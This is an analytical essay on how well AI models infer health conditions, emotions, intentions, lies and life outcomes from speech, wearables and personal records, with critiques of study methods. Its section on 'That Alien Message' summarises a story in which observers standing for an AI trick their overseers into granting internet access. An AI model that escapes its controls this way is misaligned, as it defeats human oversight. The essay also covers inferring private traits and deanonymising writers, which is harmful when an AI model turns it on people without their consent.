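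The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythm. According to the guidelines, it does not cover inferring emotions from the content of written text. An employer therefore may not use AI to look for frustration in an employee's face on a video call, but the ban does not stop the employer from using a language model to look for it in her emails, although data protection or employment law might. Yet in the tests that compared them, words were usually a better guide than faces or tone of voice to whether someone felt good or bad.

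## Health conditions

A model can guess a person's illness from circumstantial evidence, such as an emailed reminder about an appointment at a kidney clinic or a pill bottle in the background of a photo. It can also try to infer illness from bodily signs, such as the person's voice, walk, typing, heart rate or sleep.

Circumstantial evidence of a health condition often exists because someone has already diagnosed it. A doctor had presumably prescribed the ADHD drug in the Priva-See volunteer's calendar, so the model only had to identify what the drug treats. A model that infers depression from a person's voice has to make the diagnosis itself, and skill at interpreting calendars helps little with that.

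Calendars and voice recordings also tend to lead to different mistakes. A condition inferred from a calendar is usually real but may be someone else's, as with the sister-in-law's ultrasound. When a recording captures a person's slow, flat voice, the uncertainty is about the cause, which could be depression, a cold or a bad night's sleep.

Bodily signs matter most for people who have no diagnosis, because there are no related prescriptions or clinic appointments for a model to find. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the people with depression in rich countries go undetected. If software could detect depression from a phone call, it could help these people get treatment, but it could also reveal their depression to an employer or advertiser before they know about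 it themselves.

### Depression from speech

Depression might be audible because it can slow people's movements, including those that produce speech. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. The depression studies mostly found that depressed people speak more slowly and quietly, with longer pauses and a flatter pitch.

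*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites recent systems for detecting depression with reported accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5%, then shows how a model can reach such a score without learning much about depression.

The problem is speaker leakage, in which the same people's voices appear in both the training and the test data. Yeh and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ, a popular collection of interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom had questionnaire scores indicating depression. They cut the interviews into 6,545 short segments, set aside 38 of the speakers and tested every model on half of those speakers' segments. In one condition, the training data included the other half. In the other, the researchers replaced those segments with the same number from other people, so that only the overlap in speakers changed.

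One model, a fine-tuned version of the speech model wav2vec 2.0, classified 97.65% of the segments correctly when its training data included the speakers, and 58.74% when it did not.

Everyone in the collection gave one interview and had one label, so a model could label familiar speakers correctly just by recognising them. Yeh and colleagues found that the model had kept enough information to do this. From its internal representation of a segment, they could identify which of the 38 people was speaking 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. Another type of model kept almost no information about who was speaking, and it never scored above about 67% on depression, even with familiar voices.

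The 58.74% may also be lower than the accuracy of a program that called everybody healthy. About 70% of the people in the collection were not depressed, so such a program would have been right about 70% of the time if the 38 test speakers were similar. The best model in the study scored 70.31% on new speakers. Training the models to discard the speaker's identity raised the wav2vec model's accuracy on new speakers only to 62.36%.

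A clinic that used such a model to follow its patients might not notice the fault for a long time. The model would recognise returning patients and repeat their old diagnoses, which would usually be right. It would fail on the patients the clinic most needs to know about, those who had recovered or relapsed.

### Microphones and mixed datasets

Keeping the speakers separate removes only one shortcut. If a hospital records patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a model can learn to tell the rooms apart. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) describes an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease in which a classifier was nearly 100% accurate using only the silent parts of the recordings.

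The researchers looked for the same problem in five other collections by comparing whole recordings with stretches where nobody was speaking. On depression interviews, F1 scores were 0.66 to 0.75 for whole recordings, depending on the acoustic measurements used, and 0.66 to 0.74 for the stretches without speech. These stretches may contain the patient's breathing, but they should be less informative than speech.

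However, there is a simpler explanation for these scores than that the classifiers had learned to recognise rooms. They may have found little sign of depression in either speech or silence. Jouaiti and Ma weighted the F1 scores of the depressed and healthy groups by group size when averaging them, so calling everybody in this collection healthy would score about 0.66. Their evidence on rooms is better for a collection of recordings of people who stutter, made at two kinds of site. A classifier identified the site from silence alone, with an F1 of up to 0.89.

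Combining several small collections creates another shortcut. *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) combined five collections in English, Mandarin and Italian, with 590 speakers in total. The share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% in one of the Mandarin collections to 52% in the Italian one. A model could therefore do fairly well by learning that Italian speakers in the combined data are more likely to be depressed.

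A program could ignore the audio and give each speaker a score equal to the share of depressed people in their collection. The 150 depressed and 440 healthy speakers form 66,000 pairs of one depressed and one healthy person. The depressed person gets the higher score in 39,592 pairs and ties in 12,808. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (39,592 + 6,404) / 66,000, or about 0.70.

Actual models scored between 0.63 and 0.73 on the combined data. When Polak and colleagues trained the models on four collections and tested them on the fifth, the scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. For one model, the gap between the two tests shrank from 0.21 to 0.02 after the researchers removed people so that every collection had the same share of depressed speakers. Removing a similar number of people without changing the shares made almost no difference. The models were simple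 and two of the collections had only 10 or 11 depressed speakers, so better models may transfer somewhat better.

### Tests on new patients

Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, only two tested a method on an independent dataset. Only three recorded people passively, during ordinary phone calls or with a device on the wrist. Most asked people to perform a task, such as reading a passage or describing a picture.

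Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression across two independent psychiatric cohorts*, tested a method for detecting depression from speech at a second German clinic. At the first, in Aachen, the method had separated patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.93. They trained a new model on the Aachen recordings and tested it on 39 people in Oldenburg, where its AUC was 0.63. It flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy people. A model using only age, sex and years of education did about as well, with an AUC of 0.67.

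Menne and colleagues, some of whom work for the speech-analysis company ki:elements, regard this as modest evidence that the method transfers. The evidence is weak, because the AUC dropped to 0.59 when they adjusted the speech measurements for age and education. Patients in Aachen also had more crackle in their voices than healthy people when telling a sad or unpleasant story, while patients in Oldenburg had less. The researchers attribute this reversal to differences in the rooms, the tablets and the distance to the microphone.

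Other signs were more consistent, but their meaning is unclear. In the negative story, patients paused for an average total of 47 seconds, compared with 17 for healthy people. But the patients' stories were also much longer, and pauses took up a similar share of the time in both groups (58% for patients and 56% for healthy people). Most earlier studies had found that depressed people say less, so how much someone talks may depend more on the task than on the illness.

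The pregnancy study by Wiley and colleagues gives better evidence that voices carry some signal. Its ready-made model was trained on calls from about 35,000 people. Without further training, the model reached an AUC of about 0.71 on two collections of interviews with adults from outside the pregnancy study. Among the pregnant women, it scored 0.645 against one questionnaire and 0.51 against the other, as described earlier. The speaking task may also matter. Against the questionnaire that gave the higher score, the AUC was 0.65 when the women talked freely about their pregnancy, 0.60 when they talked about something else and 0.54 when they read a set text. The researchers did not test whether these differences were due to chance.

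The most impressive result comes from Karlin and colleagues, who tested a model for detecting depression on 671 phone calls between members of an American health insurer and case managers. None of these members had appeared in the data used to adjust the model. The case managers had asked the questions of a standard depression questionnaire during each call, and annotators removed that part before the model processed the rest. The testers received the questionnaire scores only after submitting the model's predictions. The AUC was 0.81, and it was the same for men and women and for all age groups.

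Some of the researchers work for the insurer, Highmark Health, and others for Ellipsis Health, which developed the model, so an independent replication would be useful, although withholding the scores was a good safeguard. The model used a transcript of the call as well as the sound, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in bodily signs. In 84% of the calls, the member was talking to a mental health professional, and many members probably said how they were feeling. The researchers also acknowledge that errors in separating the speakers affected the removal of the questionnaire, so some of the answers may not have been removed.

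The model correctly classified 72% of depressed people and 72% of healthy people at the cut-off where the two rates were equal. More than half of the members were depressed by the questionnaire's standard. At the 12% base rate used earlier for the depression screen, only about a quarter of the people the model flagged would be depressed.

### Watches and phones

A smartwatch records its wearer day and night, so it can detect things that a short voice recording cannot, such as irregular sleep. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu et al., 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on data from five million people's Fitbits and Pixel Watches. The model learned by filling in missing stretches of sensor data, which requires no medical information. The researchers then tested, in separate studies of 13,985 people, whether a simple formula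 could predict 35 facts about a person's health and lifestyle from the model's summary of their data.

They also tried to predict most of these facts from demographic information alone, which shows how much the watch data adds. The table gives AUCs for some of them.

| Target | Demographic information | Watch data |
|---|---|---|
| Currently working | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Smoking | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Taking mental health medication | 0.59 | 0.82 |
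| Diabetes | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| High blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Mild depression | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Mild anxiety | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| High cholesterol or other blood fats | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The watch did best on two facts about how someone lives, employment and smoking. People with jobs tend to get up at regular times, which a watch can record directly. The watch also estimated age very well, with a correlation of 0.92. For high blood pressure, its AUC was 0.79, only slightly better than the 0.76 from demographic information alone.

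SensorFM was better at detecting whether someone took mental health medication than whether they had depression or anxiety. This may be because some of these drugs affect heart rate and sleep, or because people who take them tend to be more severely ill. Either way, watch data may be better for identifying people in treatment than people who still need it.

These scores come from people in the same studies used to fit the formulas, and many of the diagnoses were self-reported. The researchers warn that the model may not work with other brands of watch. They recommend using it to decide who should have a proper test, not to diagnose.

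Earlier work on phones suggests that results like these can fail to hold in a new group. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes a project called GLOBEM, which collected phone and fitness-tracker data from 497 students at the University of Washington between 2018 and 2021. The project collected a new round of data each year, and some students took part more than once. According to *PULSE* (2026), the project tested 18 algorithms on its four datasets, and many of the results for depression were near chance when an algorithm was tested on a dataset it had not been trained on.

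This is discouraging because students at one university are much more alike than a phone company's customers. But the pandemic began halfway through, and a model that had linked staying at home with depression in 2019 would have performed badly in 2020. Müller and colleagues also found that predicting depression from GPS data worked much worse in a large, diverse sample than in a small sample of students.

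### Parkinson's disease

Bodily signs should be more informative for movement disorders than for depression, since many people with depression speak normally. Parkinson's disease, by definition, slows movement. It also causes stiffness and often a tremor, and doctors diagnose it largely by watching how a patient moves. A watch can measure a tremor, a keyboard can record slow or uneven typing, and a camera can film a shuffling walk.

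Speech offers a rough comparison, because Parkinson's also affects the muscles used for speaking. Jouaiti and Ma ran their silence test on recordings of 112 Spanish speakers, about half of whom had the disease. After software removed background noise, F1 scores were 0.68 to 0.74 for whole recordings and 0.48 to 0.62 for silence. In the depression interviews, speech had no such advantage over silence after noise removal.

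In the original recordings, before noise removal, silence did almost as well as speech in two of the three comparisons, even though the collectors had recorded everyone with the same equipment in the same conditions. In a second Parkinson's collection, speech beat silence in two of three comparisons after noise removal, but silence scored 0.87 in the other. That collection has only 37 people, so the test group would have had about seven, and that score could easily be luck.

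Movement sensors avoid some of these problems because background noise does not affect them. *Inertia-1* (2026) describes models trained on more than 18 million hours of data from wearable motion sensors. One test is to detect freezing of gait, in which a person with Parkinson's suddenly cannot take the next step.

Detecting a freezing episode in someone known to have Parkinson's is much easier than detecting the disease in a stranger. Arthritis can also make someone walk stiffly, and a tremor may be due to another condition or too much coffee. Parkinson's affects well under 1% of adults, so even a good test would mostly flag people who do not have it.

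### Comparing people with themselves

Most of these methods compare one person with other people, so they may miss depression in someone who normally speaks fast, or wrongly detect it in someone who normally speaks slowly. A model with a long record of the same person can look for a change instead.

A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose people's usual speaking rates differ with a standard deviation of 20 words per minute, and each person's rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. Depression slows everyone by 10 words per minute. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the AUC for telling depressed people from healthy ones would be as follows.

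| | One day's speech | Average over seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with other people | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Compared with the person's own usual rate | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Recording strangers for longer hardly helps, because averaging over more days does not remove the difference between naturally fast and slow talkers. Comparing each person's speech with their own usual rate removes that difference, and recording for more days then helps a lot. The 0.97 figure is too optimistic for real life because it is calculated as if days were independent, when a cold or a stressful deadline can affect a whole week. The calculation also treats depression as slowing everyone equally.

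In a personal record, the same phone usually makes all the recordings, so differences between microphones matter less, although a model could mistake a change of phone for a new illness. The model also can't tell whether someone is ill just by recognising their voice, as long as it has data from when they were well and when they were ill. The models that Yeh and colleagues tested had only one interview per person, so they couldn't learn how a person's speech changes with illness.

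The direct evidence is encouraging but thin. Uy and colleagues' review includes a study by Hartnagel and colleagues in which models fitted to a patient's own data predicted the severity of that patient's depression better than models applied to new patients, which performed close to chance. A second study reached a similar conclusion but used the same small dataset. In a randomised trial by Mundt and colleagues, the pauses and timing of patients' speech changed as they responded to treatment. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues came closest to passive observation by analysing the routine phone calls of people with bipolar disorder over an average of 208 days. They found links between voice and mania, but these links differed between men and women.

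Evidence that phone data can predict depression or anxiety is mixed. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people who spent more time at home had more depressive symptoms later, and another that found mostly small and non-significant links between changes in a person's phone use and later depression or anxiety.

Ji and colleagues built a system that uses general-purpose language models to judge whether someone's depression or anxiety has changed. It compares phone and wearable data from two periods, for which the person answered mental health questionnaires at least 50 days apart. Four copies of a model each examine one kind of behaviour: sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use. Another copy combines their reports, and a last one estimates how the person's questionnaire answers changed. The system has no examples from other participants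 to learn from, but the researchers report that it did as well as or better than the best conventional models, which had them.

This does not yet show that a phone company could secretly track its customers' mental health. The system needs each person's answers to the first questionnaire, and the models fitted to individual patients also relied on repeated ratings of their symptoms. The outcome is also noisy, because Ji and colleagues measured depression with two questions, scored from 0 to 6 combined, and counted a one-point change as better or worse.

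Without such answers, a model could notice that someone has begun to sleep badly and stay at home, but it could not tell why. The person might be depressed, have a new baby or have broken a leg. An email from a hospital's fracture clinic would point to the broken leg.

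## Intentions, lies and future behaviour

An intention is a decision to do something later. A person can have a desire without deciding to act on it, so a man can want a cigarette all day and still be set on not having one. People act out of habit without making a new decision each time, so they sometimes drive towards the office on a Saturday by mistake. A forecast is a claim about what somebody will do, whether or not they have decided to do it.

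Inferring what a person intends is different from forecasting what they will do. Suppose a woman's twelve-year-old washing machine has started to leak. She has not thought about replacing it, so there is no intention for a model to detect, but a shop that knew about the leak could safely forecast that she will buy a new one within months. Her neighbour has told his friends that he will stop smoking on 1 January, and he has ordered nicotine patches. He means it, but he will be smoking again by February. A model would be right to infer that he intends to quit but wrong to forecast that he will.

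A seller of nicotine patches wants to know whether the neighbour intends to quit, while a life insurer wants to know whether he will still be smoking in ten years. Most of the evidence is about forecasts, because researchers can check them by waiting, whereas they can usually check an intention only by asking the person. The accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on how far ahead it extends.

### The next few seconds

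People have little time to change their minds within a second or two, and their eyes often show what they are about to do. *TAVIS* (2026), a paper on robot vision, cites studies in which people looked at an object about 400 to 600 milliseconds before their hand began to move towards it. In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), people demonstrated tasks through a robot, and their gaze settled on the next object a median of 1.67 seconds before the robot's gripper closed. This lead is longer partly because it includes the time the robot's arm took to reach the object.

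Both figures come from starting with an action and looking back for the gaze that came before it. A model watching someone has to predict the action from the gaze, which is harder because people look at many things they never pick up. *When to Act* (2026) tested this on first-person recordings of people cooking. The model received two seconds of data on gaze, hands and surroundings, ending half a second before an action began, and had to choose the verb that described the action. Its first guess was right 40.2% of the time, and the right verb was among its top five guesses 69.9% of the time.

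Some of that accuracy probably came from the kitchen scene rather than the person's gaze, since someone holding a knife over an onion is likely to cut it. Half a second's warning could help a robot avoid someone's hand, but is little use to anyone who wants to change the person's mind.

### The next choice

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In a typical experiment, the participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points it gives. The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the rest.

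The measure was negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the option the person chose. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models psychologists had built for each experiment scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Since e^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the chosen option a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama.

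In this test, Centaur's input included the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Someone who has picked the left-hand machine six times in a row will probably pick it again, and predicting this takes no insight into the person. Some critics found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the list of past choices.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined this objection with 14 smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the past choices but blanked out what participants had seen and what they had won or lost. Across 27 experiments, this removed about three-quarters of what the models had gained from training and left them worse than chance. Some of the drop may have occurred because the blanked-out transcripts were unlike anything in the training data. Still, the drop is hard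 to reconcile with the idea that the models only continue a pattern of button presses.

Another criticism, reported in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), is that Centaur behaves very differently from people when it has to continue from its own choices instead of a real person's. In one slot-machine game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had tested the same kind of game and found that Centaur's average score was close to people's (54.1 points for Centaur and 52.8 for people). Both results can be true, because an average score does not show when a player explored.

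In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This is a serious problem for psychologists studying how people think, but not for someone who only wants to predict what a person will do next. Centaur's failure to continue from its own choices matters more to a forecaster, because any forecast of several steps has to build on earlier guesses.

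Centaur's training data also do not link the same person's choices across experiments, so the model could not learn how a person's choices when gambling relate to their choices when asked to share money. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected linked data from 601 Americans, each of whom did several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another.

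The gain was largest for choices between safe and risky rewards, or between rewards now and later. For these choices, the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 41% when given only the task, 42% when also shown a stranger's behaviour in another task, and 45% when shown the person's own behaviour instead. For tasks about learning categories and estimating values, the person's own behaviour raised the probability only from about 45% to 46%. People carry some tendencies from one situation to another, but the tendencies are weak in these games.

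The average behaviour of a group is easier to predict than the behaviour of one person. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained to predict both. In social science experiments it had not trained on, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of the effects, such as whether one version of a workplace scenario would make people more cooperative on average. Its predictions about individuals were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39–42% for leading general-purpose models. In 23 of the 29 areas tested, Chiron saw some of a person's questionnaire answers and predicted the rest, which counts as predicting behaviour only in a loose sense.

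### Six years ahead

The best-known test of long-term forecasts is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from an American study of thousands of children born in large cities around 2000. Researchers had surveyed parents, teachers and carers, tested the children and visited some homes, which produced 12,942 variables per family between birth and age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether a parent had been laid off.

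The teams trained their models on 2,121 families and did not know the outcomes for the families used in the final test. The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best R² for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only 10% smaller than from guessing the average (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9). For all six outcomes, the best models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

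*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, in case the six outcomes were an unlucky choice, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement in R² over a formula with a single variable was just 0.01.

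The most predictable outcomes were those that change slowly, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Predictions of height that used only the child's sex and height at age nine were as accurate as the best model's.

### Why the grades were hard to predict

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*). They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. The main interviewer did not know which children these were.

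They divide the error of a forecast into two parts. Let *X* be everything the data contain about a child, *Y* the child's actual grades, *f*(*X*) the forecast and *m*(*X*) the average grades of all children with exactly the same data. Then, averaged over children:

error² = (*Y* − *m*(*X*))² + (*f*(*X*) − *m*(*X*))²

The first term is the irreducible error, which exists because children with identical data get different grades. The second is the learning error, which exists because the model has to estimate the unknown *m*(*X*). A better model can reduce only the learning error.

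The interviews suggested several causes of irreducible error, including events that happened after the data ended. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died, and she later dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term in the basement playing video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

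The survey missed some facts that existed at the time and recorded others crudely. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school and her grandparents helped her attend a better one. Her average was 3.75, against a forecast of 3.04. Hennessey had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Her average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

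These explanations are persuasive partly because the families already knew the outcome. Many children play games in a basement and still get good grades, and interviews cannot establish that the basement was the cause. But the cases do show what missing information a model might find in a family's messages. It could have found out about Lola's neighbour or Hennessey's fights, but no message from Bella's childhood could have revealed that her father would die.

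Learning error comes from having too many possibilities and too few families. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 families.

### Whole populations and stated plans

Perhaps the Challenge needed more people and more detailed records. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used both, from Danish official registers that contain dated records of the jobs, pay, addresses and diagnoses of about six million people. The researchers turned each life into a sequence of events, much like a text, and trained a model called life2vec on the sequences. The model then predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years.

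The life2vec paper concludes that accurate predictions about individuals are possible. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a measure that works like a correlation between predicted and actual deaths, 11% better than earlier methods. That looks no more impressive than the best forecasts of grades in the Challenge, which correspond to a correlation of about 0.44, although the two tasks are not directly comparable. Life2vec also did better for people with more health records, so some of its success may have come from serious diagnoses.

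A language model can work with less data because it has already learned, for example, that apprenticeships tend to lead to certificates. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. It predicted the type of the next recorded event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for a conventional method. The gap was much larger when the prediction also had to include the person's age at the event (35.3% against 15.0%). Some of these events are easy to predict, since people who start military service, for example, nearly always finish it.

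The clearest comparison of records with intentions is in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026). In this Dutch study, 147 researchers predicted which adults would have a child within three years. All of them could use a survey that had asked people whether and when they planned to have a child, and some could also use registers covering the whole population. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

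| Information | F1 |
|---|---|
| Survey, basic demographics only | 0.25 |
| Survey, stated plans only | 0.64 |
| Survey, best model | 0.76 |
| Registers, best model | 0.59 |

A single answer about people's plans provided most of the predictive power, and only 38% of the submitted survey models predicted better than that answer alone. Removing the questions about plans from two models substantially reduced their performance, and the other survey questions did not make up for the loss.

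Part of the gap between the survey and register scores arises because more people in the survey had children, which raises F1. Adjusted for this, the survey model's score was 0.63. Even so, it was trained on fewer than 2,000 people, while the register model was trained on about four million. A fine-tuned language model and a version of life2vec both scored 0.57 on the registers.

Stated plans still do not fully predict who will have a child. Of 337 women with partners who said they did not expect another child, 12 had one within three years. Other couples try to have a child but do not conceive in time. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They found that even someone who knew every couple's plans would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey, even if those plans never changed.

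### Lies

A liar intends to make someone believe something the liar thinks is false. The ground truth for lie detection is therefore what the speaker believes, not whether the statement is correct. Someone who wrongly thinks a shop is shut and tells a friend it is open has lied, even though the statement is true.

People are bad at detecting lies. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that people judged statements correctly 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tend to believe what they hear.

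Software often scores far better on a particular collection of lies, but the collection may make the task too easy. In 2011, Ott and colleagues reported nearly 90% accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews. They took the truthful reviews from TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write the fake ones. A program could therefore succeed by recognising how people write about a hotel they have never visited, which would not help it detect a lie about an affair.

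*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes a test designed to remove such clues. Its texts are arguments, some written by people who believed them and some by people who did not. Models that had done well on other collections performed close to chance. Language models classified most of the texts as truthful, but leaned towards classifying them as deceptive when prompted to reason step by step. Their explanations relied on whether the facts were correct and whether the writer expressed personal opinions, neither of which reveals whether the writer believed the argument.

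Those writers were arguing on request and had much less to lose than a person lying to the police. Researchers usually study real lies using a collection of video clips from American trials, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) uses along with online and laboratory material to test language models. When Pérez-Rosas and colleagues introduced the trial clips in 2015, their software classified 60–75% of them correctly. Those figures may be too high. The labels depend largely on trial outcomes, which can be wrong. Several clips can also show the same witness, so a model may recognise the person instead of the lie, as the depression models did with familiar voices.

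A fairer test is to train a model on some collections of videos and try it on another. *DeceptionX* (2026) does this with a multimodal model and three collections, and reports that the model beat specialised lie detectors in most of these tests. But the videos come from a television game show and from studies in which volunteers lied, so the results don't show that the model would work on a fraudster.

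Lie-detection results may well fall in a new setting because no known sign accompanies every lie, and the signs that do occur vary between people and cultures. Nervousness, for example, can appear in an honest witness and be absent in a practised liar. Lies are also rare in many settings where people want to detect them, such as insurance claims, so most of a detector's flags could be false alarms, as with the depression screen.

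A model with access to someone's records can often detect a lie by checking what they say against those records, instead of judging their behaviour. If an employee says he was ill on Friday and his photos show him on a beach that afternoon, the contradiction is stronger evidence than his tone of voice. This works only when the lie is about something that left a record, and in this example the photo's date has to be right.

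### Plans a model can simply read

The same applies to intentions. People write down many of their plans, especially those that involve other people or need arranging in advance. A wedding, a house move or a change of job usually produces bookings, messages, calendar entries and drafts long before it happens. A couple's messages or fertility app may show that they are trying for a baby, and the Dutch results suggest that this would help a forecaster more than years of tax records.

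A model may still misread such a trace. A person may put a flight in a shopping basket with no real plan to travel, or leave an entry in their calendar after dropping the plan. But the task is mostly reading text and checking dates, which language models do well.

Impulses leave no such traces, because the person acts almost as soon as the idea occurs to them. Plans that someone keeps in their head, such as proposing to a girlfriend or stealing from an employer, also leave none until the person buys a ring or copies a file. The woman with the leaking washing machine hasn't planned anything, but a model could forecast a purchase from a message complaining about the puddle.

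It is hard to infer how firmly someone will stick to a plan. A smoker's order for nicotine patches shows that he intends to quit, and his messages to friends may sound completely determined. But if he also ordered patches in each of the last four Januaries, those receipts are a better guide to whether he will.

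## What a more capable model could add, and what no model can extract

Many of the models in these studies were out of date by late 2026, and their successors will be better at interpreting the same messages, photos and recordings. They can add only the information about a person that is in the data and that current models miss.

### That Alien Message

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, is the best-known argument that observers miss nearly everything. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a sequence timed for observers on Earth. In a month and a half, people record about four million bits, which they eventually interpret as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From these and later messages, people infer the physics of the senders' world and then the senders' psychology,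 and they trick the senders into giving them internet access. The senders, who are slow and not very bright, stand for humans, and the people on Earth stand for an AI.

The argument has four premises:

1. Data limit what anyone can infer from them, but the limit is very high. An observer can expect each bit to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle single out one possibility in a million.
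2. Human beings, even Einstein, come nowhere near this limit.
3. The laws that produced the data are simple enough for a better observer to find.
4. Facts are connected, so an observer who understands the physics of a world can go on to infer things about its inhabitants.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligent AI watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If so, an AI with ten years of someone's email might infer things about them that no current study would suggest.

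The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is plausible for physics, where a short equation applies everywhere and every falling apple is evidence for the same law. It is less plausible for people, because much of what an observer might want to know about them is accidental. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply to this kind of argument, gives the example of a man who mentions that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can tell the sex of the third from that statement. Additional data, such as his Facebook photos, might settle it.

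The fourth premise is true but weaker than it seems in the story. A video of a falling rock reveals something about whoever filmed it, since a camera that records three colours was probably built by creatures that see three. But a great many psychologies would fit that fact. Similarly, knowing that a woman is a nurse in Leeds narrows down what she is like, but nurses in Leeds vary a lot.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal objects to the apple example. Under Newton's law, two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on each with a force billions of times stronger, so no webcam could detect the attraction. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The pictures of an apple and grass in titotal's post were also generated by software that did not include general relativity,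 so no one could validly deduce the theory from them.

This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who claimed only that the AI would be considering relativity, not that it would be confident in it. But considering a hypothesis is much easier than finding evidence for it. Anyone can wonder whether a colleague is pregnant without having any evidence that she is.

### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory makes the limit precise. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains the basic ideas with playing cards. Identifying the suit of a random card takes two yes-or-no answers, so its uncertainty, or entropy, is 2 bits. Someone who learns that the card is red still needs one more answer, so the colour provides 1 bit of information about the suit. The general formula for this reduction, called mutual information, is:

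I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here Y is the fact in question, X is the data, H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y without the data and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains with them. Now let t(X) be anything an observer computes from the data, such as a summary or a long chain of reasoning. The data-processing inequality is:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing data about a person cannot yield more information about them than the data contain. Anyone who has the data can compute the output of the processing, so having both is no more informative than having the data alone, and discarding the data cannot help. For example, someone who knows only that a card is red cannot work out whether it is a heart or a diamond, however long they think about it.

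The same thing happens inside an AI system when an early step discards information. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, which matched people's older Reddit comments to their newer ones, software first cut 10,000 candidates to a shortlist of 15. The right person was on the shortlist about 80% of the time. In the other cases, the model that chose from the shortlist could not pick the right person, however well it reasoned.

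X has to include everything the observer has about the person. When Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of anonymous reviews, X was the review plus any of the reviewer's published writing in the model's training data. A newer model may therefore do better partly because it has seen more of someone's writing, which is consistent with the inequality.

### Usable information

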